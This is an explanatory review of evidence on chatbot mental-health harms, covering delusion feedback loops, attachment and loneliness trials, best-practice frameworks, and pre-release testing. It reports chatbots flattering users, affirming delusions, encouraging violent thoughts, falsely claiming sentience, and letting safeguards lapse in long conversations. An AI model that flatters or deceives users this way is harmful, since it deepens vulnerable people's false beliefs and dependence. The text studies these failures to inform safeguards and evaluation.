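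Patient records include people whose cases never reach a newspaper or medical journal. In a Danish study summarised by Abesadze and colleagues, Olsen and colleagues (2026) searched a large psychiatric service's notes from September 2022 to June 2025 for mentions of chatbot use. They found 38 patients, with a median age of 28, whose notes linked chatbots to new or worsening symptoms. Delusions were the most common problem, but some patients had used chatbots to research suicide methods, cut calories or seek reassurance compulsively. The study didn't systematically measure how much each patient used a chatbot. Psychiatrists who never asked about chatbots would have had nothing to record, so the true number could be higher, but some of the 38 might have deteriorated without using a chatbot.

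Because of such gaps, *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) prefers the term "AI-associated psychosis" to the popular "AI psychosis", which implies that AI causes the psychosis, something nobody has established. *The Parallel Consultation* (2026), a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, concludes that existing reports can suggest mechanisms but can't show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

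### The belief feedback loop

Radio and television have long supplied material for delusions without necessarily causing them. Chatbots differ because they answer. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, argue that a user's belief and a chatbot's agreement can strengthen each other. Their title borrows a psychiatric term for two people who share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. In the case of the man who suspects his neighbours of signalling with their porch lights, the loop would work like this:

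1. During training, people rate the chatbot's replies and tend to favour those that match their own beliefs, so agreeable replies become more likely.
2. The man mentions his suspicion, and the chatbot affirms it in fluent, confident prose.
3. He takes the reply as independent support and becomes more certain.
4. He comes back with a stronger claim. This becomes part of the text from which the chatbot produces its next reply, which is then likely to go further.
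5. As he grows attached to the chatbot and sees less of other people, he has fewer chances to hear that he is wrong.

Some invented numbers show how quickly this could happen. Suppose he starts out thinking there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that the neighbours are signalling, and assumes the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with him if he is right as if he is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, each reply that agrees with him doubles his odds, so after five replies they are 32 to 9, or a 78% chance. But if the chatbot would have agreed with him either way, its replies were not evidence and he should have stayed at 10%. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reports simulations in which even users who follow the rules of probability perfectly are at risk of spiralling into false beliefs. The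 simulations show that the loop is possible in principle, and researchers have begun to test whether its parts work in practice.

Simulated-user audits provide good evidence that chatbots affirm delusional claims. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, a language model played users with conspiracy theories, manic ideas or pseudoscientific discoveries in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Half took place on ChatGPT's public chat page and half through the API, and two assistants graded every reply. On the chat page, ChatGPT-4o showed three times as much negative behaviour per turn as ChatGPT-5, after weighting for intensity. Even ChatGPT-5 flattered the user nearly once per turn. In one conversation, the simulated user kept typing while claiming to be in an ambulance and then at the hospital, and ChatGPT-5 went along with it.

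The interface affected harmful replies as well as referrals to help. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the API as on the chat page, so a researcher who tested only the API would have overestimated the danger to ordinary users of that model and underestimated it for ChatGPT-5. The results also became outdated quickly. In August 2025, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive when tested through the API. When the researchers tried the same prompts in October, positive behaviour was much more common than negative, although the model's name had not changed. Audits like this can establish that a product gives dangerous replies, but not how those replies affect people.

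It is less clear that a chatbot's agreement makes people more certain of their views. Two experiments, neither about delusions, had different results. In the first, from *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule online while talking to a chatbot. The default replies of a popular chatbot made them more confident but brought them no closer to the answer. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) found no such effect in a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. People who discussed personal matters with a sycophantic chatbot became no more certain of their views than people who used a neutral one. That may be because the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations, which removes part of the feedback loop between user and chatbot.

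There is some evidence that a user's beliefs change the chatbot's replies in turn. Dohnány's team ran 300 simulated conversations about a worrying event at work, with the same language model playing both the user and the chatbot. Paranoia in either role increased paranoia in the other. But a simulated user's beliefs may change differently from a person's, so researchers also need logs of real conversations.

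### What real chat logs add

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. An AI model labelled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. Of the users' messages, 15.5% showed delusional thinking. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21.2% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases.

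These logs show in detail what happened to people who were badly affected. But many of the 19 came from a support group, and the researchers left out logs that contained no delusions and had no logs from similar people who stayed well. Sycophancy might be just as common in harmless conversations, in which case it couldn't be the whole explanation.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used what appear to be the same 19 people's logs to test whether influence runs in both directions. For each message, they estimated the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) that it endorsed a delusion:

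log-odds = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

Here α is the speaker's baseline, z₁ is the lingering influence of the speaker's own earlier delusional messages, and z₂ is the lingering influence of the other party's. The β values set how strongly z₁ and z₂ count. Each delusional message adds to the corresponding z, which is then multiplied by e^(−λ) per turn, so a message's influence halves every (ln 2)/λ turns.

A model in which chatbots influence users fitted the logs much better than one in which they don't. Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, with a half-life of 0.46 turns. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker at first but had a half-life of 0.81 turns, so it was the larger of the two after about two turns. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest accumulated influence, on average roughly tripling the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion. If that is right, chatbots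 need to be able to retract their own false statements as well as flatter users less.

This is the best test so far of the loop as a whole, but it relies on timing alone. Several sleepless nights, for example, could make a user's messages more delusional and also change what the user asks of the chatbot. Human raters also judged that about a third of the user messages automatically labelled delusional were not. An encouraging reply doesn't prove that the chatbot made things worse, because flatly contradicting a delusional person often doesn't work either. To settle the matter, an experiment would have to try to make people delusional, which would be unethical.

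### Following users over time

Researchers can study loneliness and attachment more directly, because these are common and mild enough to measure in volunteers. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it intensively at the start tended later to use it more for companionship and to confide in it more. Those who kept up their use had lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with other people in person.

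This result fits the idea that chatbots displace human contact, but the timing is weaker evidence than it appears. Heavy use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being a year later. The link was indirect, through later use, which the researchers measured in the same follow-up survey as in-person contact and well-being. People who turned to a chatbot after their friendships collapsed during the year would show the same pattern.

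### Randomised trials

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to nine groups and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The groups differed in whether people typed, spoke to a neutral voice or spoke to an expressive one, and in whether they discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but less dependent on the chatbot. For a given amount of use, people in the voice groups were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed.

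The trial also found that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. But participants were not randomly assigned a length of use. They chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, so lonelier people may have talked more. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but every group used a chatbot, so the fall could have had another cause, such as the season.

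Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, controlled how warm a chatbot was, though not how many minutes people used it. They adjusted a model's internal calculations to make five versions, from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. 2,028 British adults each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. The warm versions made people sadder about ending their conversations than the cold versions did, by 6 points on a 100-point scale. Attachment was highest with a moderately warm version, rather than the warmest. The typical model released in 2025 was fairly close to that level of warmth.

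Over the month, people's enjoyment of the warm versions faded while their attachment grew. In 23% of participants, the researchers saw signs of wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern that also occurs in addiction. They estimated that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one (a difference of about 4 percentage points), and one more for every 11 when a warm version was combined with emotional topics. The pattern comes from people's ratings and is not a diagnosis. After a month, the warm versions had no measurable effect on users' emotional or social health.

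The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues isolated the effect of sycophancy. Users of the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for users of the neutral one. The first group spent no less time with other people but seem to have enjoyed it less. The difference is small and the measure was exploratory, so the result needs replicating. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% preferred to continue with the sycophantic one, so letting users choose a chatbot's style won't necessarily protect them.

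### What happens when people stop

These trials mostly compare one chatbot with another. Zhao and colleagues came closer to testing chatbot use itself. They paid ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, randomly assigning them to stop for one day or two weeks, and used a browser extension to block 36 services. The two-week group was slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment ended, when participants could use AI again, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Mood and general well-being did not change significantly.

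Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from AI. People who had used ChatGPT for longer overall benefited more from stopping, but those who used it for more minutes a day did not benefit more. This doesn't fit the simple idea that each extra minute of use does more harm.

The experiment is the best evidence that ordinary chatbot use makes some people lonelier, but it has weaknesses. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Participants knew which group they were in, which may have affected their answers. Everyone had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, so the sample probably left out the people most attached to it.

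### Benefits and net harm

Chatbots also help people. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness, more than watching YouTube or writing a journal and about as much as talking to a stranger. In another study, daily texting with a human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with an AI companion, although the human pairs had first met briefly in person. College students who received a wellness companion for six weeks reported better well-being than students who didn't.

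The evidence for treatment is promising too. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which a therapy chatbot reduced symptoms in adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders, compared with people on a waiting list. This suggests the chatbot was better than no treatment, but it doesn't show that it was as good as a therapist or that a general-purpose assistant would also reduce symptoms.

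A conversation with a chatbot can cheer someone up this evening, but a year of such conversations can leave them lonelier if it takes the place of seeing friends. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warm versions of the chatbot improved people's mood more than the cold ones did, but this benefit shrank over the month.

Net harm is the harm a chatbot does minus the good it does, both compared with what users would otherwise have done. Suppose a chatbot comforts 100 lonely people and leaves 40 others more isolated. If none of the 100 had anywhere else to turn, more people gain than lose. But if 80 of them would otherwise have rung a friend and felt just as comforted, only 20 gain and the chatbot does net harm. Severity also matters, since a slightly better evening for many people doesn't obviously make up for one person's psychotic episode.

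A company should prevent avoidable harm even if its chatbot does more good than harm overall. For example, a developer should stop its chatbot from endorsing delusions if it can do so without making the chatbot less comforting to everyone else.

### How strong the evidence is for each harm

A ranking by strength of evidence puts some of the gravest harms last, partly because they are rare. Au Yeung and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a trial the size of Kirk's would include one or two such people in any given week, too few for a comparison. As of late 2026, the order is roughly this:

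1. Attachment has the strongest evidence, because random assignment and a dose-response curve both show that warmer chatbots increase it. How often it turns into lasting dependence is unknown.
2. Loneliness and reduced human contact come next. A randomised trial of stopping found small effects, and the year-long survey of Character.AI users is consistent with them.
3. Bad advice has clearly hurt some individuals, such as the man who took bromide, but nobody has a good estimate of how many.
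4. Lower satisfaction with other people rests on one randomised trial and an exploratory measure.
5. Loss of mental skills is plausible. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, report that overreliance goes with poorer cognitive and academic performance, but struggling students may also rely on chatbots more.
6. Reinforced delusions have support from case reports, patient records, chat logs and audits. However, Diel's team found only seven articles on the subject among the 119 they reviewed, and no study has compared similar people with and without a chatbot.
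7. Suicide and self-harm have the weakest causal evidence, which consists mainly of press reports, lawsuits and a small number of logs and patient records. Some users say that a chatbot reduced their suicidal thoughts, so it isn't even clear whether chatbots raise or lower the risk on average.

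## Choosing and judging a best-practice framework

Companies that have evidence that warm chatbots increase attachment still have to decide how to respond. Many look for advice in a best-practice framework, a document that sets out voluntary guidelines for how organisations should handle a kind of risk.

Unlike a best-practice framework, a law binds everyone it covers and usually carries penalties. A technical standard is normally voluntary, as a framework is, but its requirements are meant to be precise enough for an inspector to check. A company policy applies only to that company's staff and products, and the company can change it whenever it wants.

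A framework can still have legal consequences. Texas gives some protection to a company that finds its own violation of the state's AI law through internal review, if it substantially follows a recognised framework. Courts can also treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but it isn't conclusive. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, although carrying them was not yet the general custom. A chatbot company that follows a weak framework could likewise lose a negligence case, even if following that framework is common practice.

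### Managing risk across a company

The best-known American framework is the *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, released in January 2023. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists the framework's four functions as govern, map, measure and manage. Nora, the invented 15-year-old, used a companion app. Governing that app's risks would include deciding who reads messages flagged for self-harm, and mapping them would include noticing that teenagers lie about their age. Measuring would mean counting the flagged messages that nobody read, and managing would mean hiring someone to read them or shutting the feature down. The suggested actions "do not constitute a checklist", so each organisation picks the ones that suit it.

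The generative AI profile, a companion document published in July 2024, applies the framework to systems such as chatbots. It covers 12 risks and suggests about 200 actions. One of the risks, "human-AI configuration", includes over-reliance and emotional entanglement. The profile also recommends that organisations consider users' emotional entanglement when retiring a system, which is relevant to people who grieve for a companion chatbot that has been withdrawn.

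On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of version 2.0 of the framework for public comment. Its title replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Until NIST finishes the draft, version 1.0 and the profile are the texts to use.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers a company's "AI management system", meaning its policies, responsibilities and internal checks. The company must assess how its AI could affect individuals and society, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. Unlike the American framework, the standard allows an outside body to certify that a company meets it. But the certificate covers the company's processes, so a certified company could still have a chatbot that affirms delusions, as long as the company had assessed that risk and dealt with it by its own criteria.

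The standard also fits general-purpose assistants poorly. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe that it and similar standards mainly address narrow AI (systems built for a limited range of tasks). Risk management normally starts from a product's intended use, which is easy to state for a program that books hospital appointments but hard to state for ChatGPT, because people use it for almost anything. Ziosi's team want companies to consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse as well, but even a complete list of misuses would leave out most side effects.

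Standards also define risk differently. Ziosi and colleagues explain that general management standards define it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while safety standards define it by the probability and severity of harm to people. Under the general definition, a company whose objective is growth could regard a user's dependence as a benefit. ISO/IEC 42001 partly guards against this by requiring organisations to assess the effects on individuals.

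### Matching safeguards to particular harms

Two older frameworks deal more directly with chatbots. The World Economic Forum published *Chatbots RESET*, a framework for healthcare, in 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out. It has ten principles and 75 actions for developers, healthcare providers and regulators. Its safety principle lists addiction as a harm to avoid.

The Forum sorted chatbots into four types by the seriousness of the patient's condition and by how much the chatbot's information affects decisions about care. A chatbot that gives out a clinic's opening hours is Type I, and one that proposes treatment for a critical condition is Type IV. Each action is optional, suggested or required, depending on the type. A general-purpose assistant does not fit this scheme, because one conversation can go from opening hours to a suicidal crisis within a minute. Its company would have to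 treat it as Type IV all the time or detect when the risk changes.

LILAC, which Stanley and Lettie published at MITRE in 2024, starts from things that had gone wrong. They searched a public database of AI incidents, found 135 that mentioned chatbots or language models, and kept the 52 in which something the chatbot generated had led or could lead to harm. From these they derived ten categories of risk, and they collected 30 possible safeguards from research papers, interviews and commercial products. A team uses LILAC in four steps:

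1. Choose a risk to work on, such as harmful advice.
2. For each phase of a conversation, from the user's message to the displayed reply, list the safeguards that the chatbot has or could have.
3. Choose which ones to implement, given the project's priorities and resources.
4. Write down which safeguards cover which risk.

Their worked example is bad advice, such as the weight-loss tips that an American eating disorder charity's chatbot gave to people seeking help in 2023. The team could block requests for advice on certain topics or answer them with expert-approved text. It could also instruct the model to avoid predictable mistakes, use the majority answer from several models, have an expert check replies, and follow up by helping the user think about whether the advice applies to them.

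This reasoning comes from the "Swiss cheese model" in accident research, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and harm gets through only where the holes line up. Suppose three safeguards each miss one dangerous reply in ten. If they fail independently, one dangerous reply in 1,000 gets past all three. But if they all miss the same replies, perhaps because none of them detects a suicidal remark phrased as a joke, one in ten gets through, and adding a fourth safeguard with the same blind spot would not reduce that number.

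LILAC covers bad advice much better than attachment, matching 25 of the 30 safeguards to bad advice and only eight to emotional bonds. None of the eight changes how the model generates replies or has a person review them. This is a serious gap, because the trial by Kirk and colleagues found that the model's warmth affected attachment. One of the eight is a website disclaimer, although Stanley and Lettie note that controlled studies don't support the effects companies expect from disclaimers. They also included some matches because they could explain to each other how the safeguard might work, so LILAC's matches are suggestions to test.

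### Guidance from health bodies and AI companies

The American Psychological Association's health advisory on chatbots and wellness apps (November 2025) is useful partly because it also includes guidance for users and clinicians. It advises people not to substitute these products for a qualified professional. It calls for measures to prevent unhealthy dependence and for specific safeguards for children, teenagers and other vulnerable people. It also urges legislators to stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals, and health systems and professional groups to train clinicians in AI.

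In 2024 the World Health Organization (WHO) published guidance on large multi-modal models, which handle images and other data as well as text. The guidance contains more than 40 recommendations for governments, companies and healthcare providers. WHO recommends that developers involve patients and clinicians from the early stages of design, and that governments require independent audits of widely used models after release, with published results broken down by user group. The guidance is about healthcare, so a companion chatbot sold as entertainment falls largely outside it.

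AI companies have written their own codes. Anthropic uses the constitution it published in January 2026 to train its Claude models. According to this document, Claude should give weight to a user's long-term wellbeing, avoid flattery, and not encourage reliance that the person wouldn't endorse on reflection. Claude can provide emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. A deployer can restrict what Claude discusses, but Claude should still refer people to emergency services when a life is at risk.

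This fills part of LILAC's gap because it is meant to shape the replies themselves. But it is hard to tell whether a model has complied. For example, the lonely student who prefers a chatbot to friends might endorse that preference on reflection, then regret it months later.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct (September 2026) puts human control first, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The draft would require Microsoft's models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. These requirements protect users' wellbeing only indirectly, since a chatbot can obey every order to stop and still flatter someone into a delusion. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training and expects a revised version to guide development from 2027.

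### Tasks without an owner

The table compares the six frameworks from outside the AI companies. Several tasks have an owner only in healthcare, and the last three tasks have no owner.

| Task | Who has to do it | Frameworks that cover it without fixing who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Test a chatbot before release | Developers and healthcare providers (Chatbots RESET) | NIST's framework; ISO/IEC 42001 |
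| Record mistakes and pass them to the developer | Healthcare providers (Chatbots RESET) | NIST's framework; ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Audit a widely used model after release | Independent auditors, on governments' orders (World Health Organization) | NIST's framework |
| Train clinicians to understand chatbots | Health systems and professional groups (American Psychological Association) | None |
| Give harmed users a way to complain and seek redress | Developers, healthcare providers and regulators (Chatbots RESET) | NIST's framework |
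| Prepare attached users for the loss of a chatbot | Nobody | NIST's generative AI profile |
| Find out whether a user referred to a helpline got help | Nobody | None |
| Publish how many people a known fault could have affected | Nobody | None |

The missing follow-up on helplines matters because a referral helps only if someone answers. If the chatbot had given a number to the woman who wrote at three in the morning, its company could have counted the referral as a success even if she gave up after 40 minutes on hold. Contacting her afterwards might feel intrusive, so the company could instead ask users, when they next open the app, whether they reached anyone, and publish only the totals.

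Newer work hasn't settled who should be responsible for what. More than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere attended a May 2026 workshop on handling AI incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on the results, lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the areas for future work.

### Five tests for a framework

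A company can follow a vague framework without changing anything, so it helps to put five questions to any framework before relying on it:

1. Who has to act? "Stakeholders should promote safety" gives the job to nobody.
2. What is the threshold? There should be a number, or at least a clear event, that separates acceptable from unacceptable performance.
3. What evidence does the company have to produce, and who sees it?
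4. Does the framework cover general-purpose assistants, or only products sold for health or companionship?
5. What happens after a failure?

A short rule can pass all five, as this invented example shows. Any company that offers a chatbot to the public must have a trained person read each message flagged for self-harm within ten minutes. Every month, the company must publish the share of flagged messages it failed to read in time. If the share exceeds 1%, it must switch off role-play until it has fixed the problem. The owner of Nora's app would have failed immediately, because it ignored both of her flagged messages.

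The 1% might be the wrong number, but people can debate and change it. A bigger weakness is that the company could improve its score by making the filter flag fewer messages. The rule would therefore need a second measure, such as the share of test messages about self-harm that the filter catches.

NIST's framework, together with its profile, covers general-purpose assistants. Each organisation should define roles for its own staff, but the framework doesn't divide the work between organisations, such as the owner of Nora's app and the developer of the model. It sets no risk threshold, because each organisation decides how much risk it will tolerate. It recommends a great deal of documentation, but outsiders have no right to see it. The framework is firmer about failure. Where severe harm is occurring, development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage the risk, although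 the organisation itself decides whether the harm is severe.

Chatbots RESET, the World Economic Forum's framework, has nearly the opposite strengths. It is the clearest of these frameworks on who acts, since it assigns every action to developers, providers or regulators. It also does well on evidence, since it calls for buyers to ask developers for proof that a chatbot works and for audits of the chatbot's workflows at least once a year. It has no numerical threshold, although one action is to determine an acceptable range of performance and investigate departures from it. After an accident, it calls for a full explanation, insurance that covers chatbot malpractice and a way for users to seek redress, but it does not include suspending a dangerous chatbot. It covers only healthcare, so it fails completely on general-purpose assistants.

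A company could combine the two, using NIST's list of risks and the Forum's way of assigning jobs, but it would still have no threshold. *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) argues that existing frameworks often lack enforceable controls and proposes "gates" at each stage of an AI system's life. Each gate has a measurable condition that determines whether a model moves forward or the company goes back to an earlier version. The gates cover performance and safety, legal compliance, and carbon and water use. Catapang has published a plan for evaluating them but no results yet.

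A general framework can reasonably leave out numerical thresholds because it has to work for a bank as well as a companion app, and a threshold that was sensible in 2024 may be too lax for a better model. Some harms also appear too late for a test before release to measure, such as how lonely users will be after a month. A reasonable compromise is to let each company set its own thresholds, provided that it publishes them before testing and explains any later change. Outsiders could then see whether it had loosened a threshold to get a product released.

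### Who writes the frameworks

NIST's drafting process was unusually open. The agency asked for information, published several drafts for comment and held workshops. According to NIST, more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed over 18 months. Anyone can read the feedback. But commenting on successive drafts takes time, so it is easier for large companies, which can pay staff to do it, than for individuals such as bereaved parents, who have to do it after work.

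Governments can also change a framework for political reasons. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), according to a notice on the framework's web edition. Misinformation can affect the advice people get from chatbots about health, money and law, so removing references to it could weaken guidance on one of the better-documented harms.

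National standards bodies send experts to draft international standards, then vote on the text. A final draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Many of the experts work for companies with products in the field. They know how the technology works, but they also have an interest in favoring requirements that their employers already meet. ISO sells the finished standard, so users who want to know what a certificate means have to pay to read it.

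Chatbots RESET shows industry's role most plainly. Mitsubishi Chemical Holdings supported the project and seconded an employee to help lead it. All four forewords are by executives of companies whose staff took part. The Forum thanks 22 contributors by name, 13 of them from companies. The others include academics, a doctor and an official from Singapore, but nobody from a patients' organisation.

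The finished document doesn't show who argued for which sentence, but some of its features are consistent with who was invited. The project's stated aim was broad adoption of health chatbots, with as much benefit and as little harm as possible. Patients might have asked for more attention to when a clinic shouldn't use a chatbot at all. The transparency principle requires a chatbot to tell users about its limits, except where its intended purpose requires not telling them. None of the 75 actions is for patients to carry out, and patients appear mainly as people to inform, test or protect.

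MITRE's two researchers didn't consult users either, but they drew on incident reports, which reflect some of users' experience. LILAC includes the risk that a chatbot forms an emotional bond and then violates it, because Replika users had complained publicly when their companions suddenly changed. But incident reports are biased toward sudden changes that upset thousands of people, because a slow loss of friendships doesn't make the news.

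Users would bring knowledge that companies and experts often lack, such as which helpline messages feel dismissive and when a chatbot they used for work became a confidant. A drafting body could pay former heavy users, parents and bereaved families for their time, as it would pay a consultant. It should also publish its reasons for rejecting their proposals, because otherwise the drafters could simply ignore them. Someone who depends on a chatbot for support and someone whose son died after conversations with one may want opposite rules, and the drafters would still have to choose.

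### Do companies live up to their principles?

In *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared what OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek had said about responsible AI with their chatbots' responses. Responsible AI has no agreed definition, so the researchers assembled one from keywords such as "safety", "privacy", "fair" and "human rights".

They read the companies' websites to see whether each defined responsible AI, connected it to its chatbot's design and identified anyone accountable for failures. They also counted keywords in technical reports from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, but not xAI, which had not published one in time. Finally, they asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 the same questions about how their makers had trained them to respect users' rights, be fair, be inclusive, support democratic values and learn from feedback.

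Google's website had the most on responsible AI, and OpenAI's concentrated on safety. None of the four companies explained how its commitments shaped its chatbot or named a person or board accountable for them. The keywords made up 391 of about 97,900 words in the technical reports, or 0.4% (the paper misprints this as .004%). Almost half of the 391 were forms of "safety", while "human rights", "human-centered" and "public interest" never appeared. The chatbots' answers were broad. When the researchers asked about users' rights, all four discussed privacy but no other rights.

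Aaronson and Moreno conclude that the companies have not made responsible AI a priority. Their finding about accountability is the most useful, because anyone can check it and harmed users need to know whom to contact. The word count is much weaker evidence. It treats "account" as a form of "accountability", and more than half of DeepSeek's 65 keywords were forms of "open", which in a technical report may just refer to open-source software. A company could also raise its score by adding keywords without changing its practices.

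The interviews with the chatbots are even weaker evidence. A language model can't reliably report how its maker trained it and may invent a plausible account. The researchers accept that chatbots only predict likely words, but argue that the answers still reflect the companies' training priorities. Even if they do, a chatbot that fluently describes its commitment to users may still treat them badly.

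The study comes closest to checking the chatbots' claims against actual conduct when it discusses privacy. All four chatbots said their makers had trained them to protect it, yet the researchers cite reports that OpenAI and xAI had used private conversations without direct permission, and that some of these had become searchable on the web. The researchers did not examine how the chatbots treat a person who is suicidal, deluded or dependent. Checking a promise about users' wellbeing requires sending the chatbot messages like those such a person would write and grading the replies.

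## Testing before release, and why it is not enough

Before releasing a model, developers can send it messages like those a distressed user might write, ask clinicians to judge the replies, and let a small share of users try it. These tests catch many faults, but they can't show how a chatbot will behave with hundreds of millions of people in the months after release.

### What a developer can test

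In the simplest test, the chatbot responds to a single message. Some of Anthropic's test messages show clear danger, such as a request for methods of self-harm from someone in crisis. Others are harmless, such as a question about research on suicide prevention, because a chatbot can also fail by refusing to help. Some are ambiguous, such as fiction that might be about the writer. Anthropic runs these tests without the hidden instructions used in its app, so the results show the model's own tendencies but not exactly what a user of the app would see.

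Tests that use a single message can't reveal problems that develop slowly. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT may correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an unsafe answer many messages later.

Developers can test long conversations with scripts or simulations. In a scripted test, they supply all the earlier messages and the new model writes only the next reply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes very long scripts in which an older model has already replied badly, to test whether the new model continues in the same way. In a simulation, another language model plays the user and responds to each reply. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues,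 2026) describes simulated users who hold back medical details at first, to test whether the chatbot asks the right questions before giving advice.

Deployers can run simulations too. The digital bank Nubank runs 100 simulated customer conversations in under ten minutes, according to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026). But the simulations use imitations of any tools that could change a customer's records, so they don't show what the real tools would do to an account.

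Another language model usually grades the replies, because there are too many for people to read. Montgomery-Taylor's team, most of whom work at Google, warn that such graders tend to favour long answers and answers like their own. Developers therefore need to check the grades against clinicians' judgements. But two physicians' ratings commonly differ by 30–40% or more, so when a new version scores slightly better than the last, the only reason may be that different people graded it.

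Clinicians can also help define a good reply. More than 170 mental health experts worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT's replies to people in distress, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). The company says unsatisfactory replies fell by 65–80%, measured against its own standard.

Finally, a developer can run an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new model while the rest keep the old one. The developer then compares the two groups' ratings and usage. Unlike a script or simulation, an A/B test shows how real people respond.

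### What should stop a release

In standard risk management, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, a company judges a risk against criteria it set beforehand, which makes a bad result harder to explain away. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues want clinicians and developers to agree on pass marks for each product based on its risks.

A rule for stopping a release works better if it sets both the number of tests and the number of failures allowed. For example, a developer could commit to running 10,000 simulated conversations with suicidal users and holding the model back if more than two go badly. Stopping a release after a single dangerous reply, with no set number of tests, would reward companies for running fewer tests.

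The developer should also hold a model back if it handles suicide, delusions or dependence clearly worse than the model users already have. If experienced testers feel that something is wrong but no test measures it, the developer should delay the release until someone has built a test.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025 was a borderline case. In scripted tests for emotional reliance, the company's term for unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT, both versions of the model did slightly worse than their predecessors. But in A/B tests, the Thinking version did better than its predecessor, with high statistical confidence, so releasing it was defensible. The Instant version seemed to do worse in the A/B tests too, though with low confidence. It did better than the August version, but users already had a newer one from October. A longer trial would have been more cautious.

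A model can be fit for release in one product and not in another. Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it found some regressions in how the model responded to users who discussed suicide and self-harm, according to its safety test report, the *System Card* (2026). The company largely dealt with them by changing the hidden instructions on its own website, claude.ai. This is a reasonable fix if the developer then repeats the tests on the finished product, but other deployers write their own instructions, so they don't automatically get it. When Anthropic tested a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety instructions on claude.ai again improved its behaviour.

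### The argument for continuous monitoring

Even a model that passes every test needs post-deployment monitoring, the continuous collection and analysis of evidence about how a released chatbot behaves and what effects it has. The argument runs as follows:

1. Rare harms escape tests.
2. Tests do not match real use.
3. The product changes after release.
4. People's use of it changes too.
5. So evidence from before release expires, and the company has to keep collecting new evidence.

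### Rare harms

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of this result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the developer can therefore rule out a rate higher than 1 in 1,000, but not a lower one. Statisticians call this the "rule of three", because n tests without a failure put an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate.

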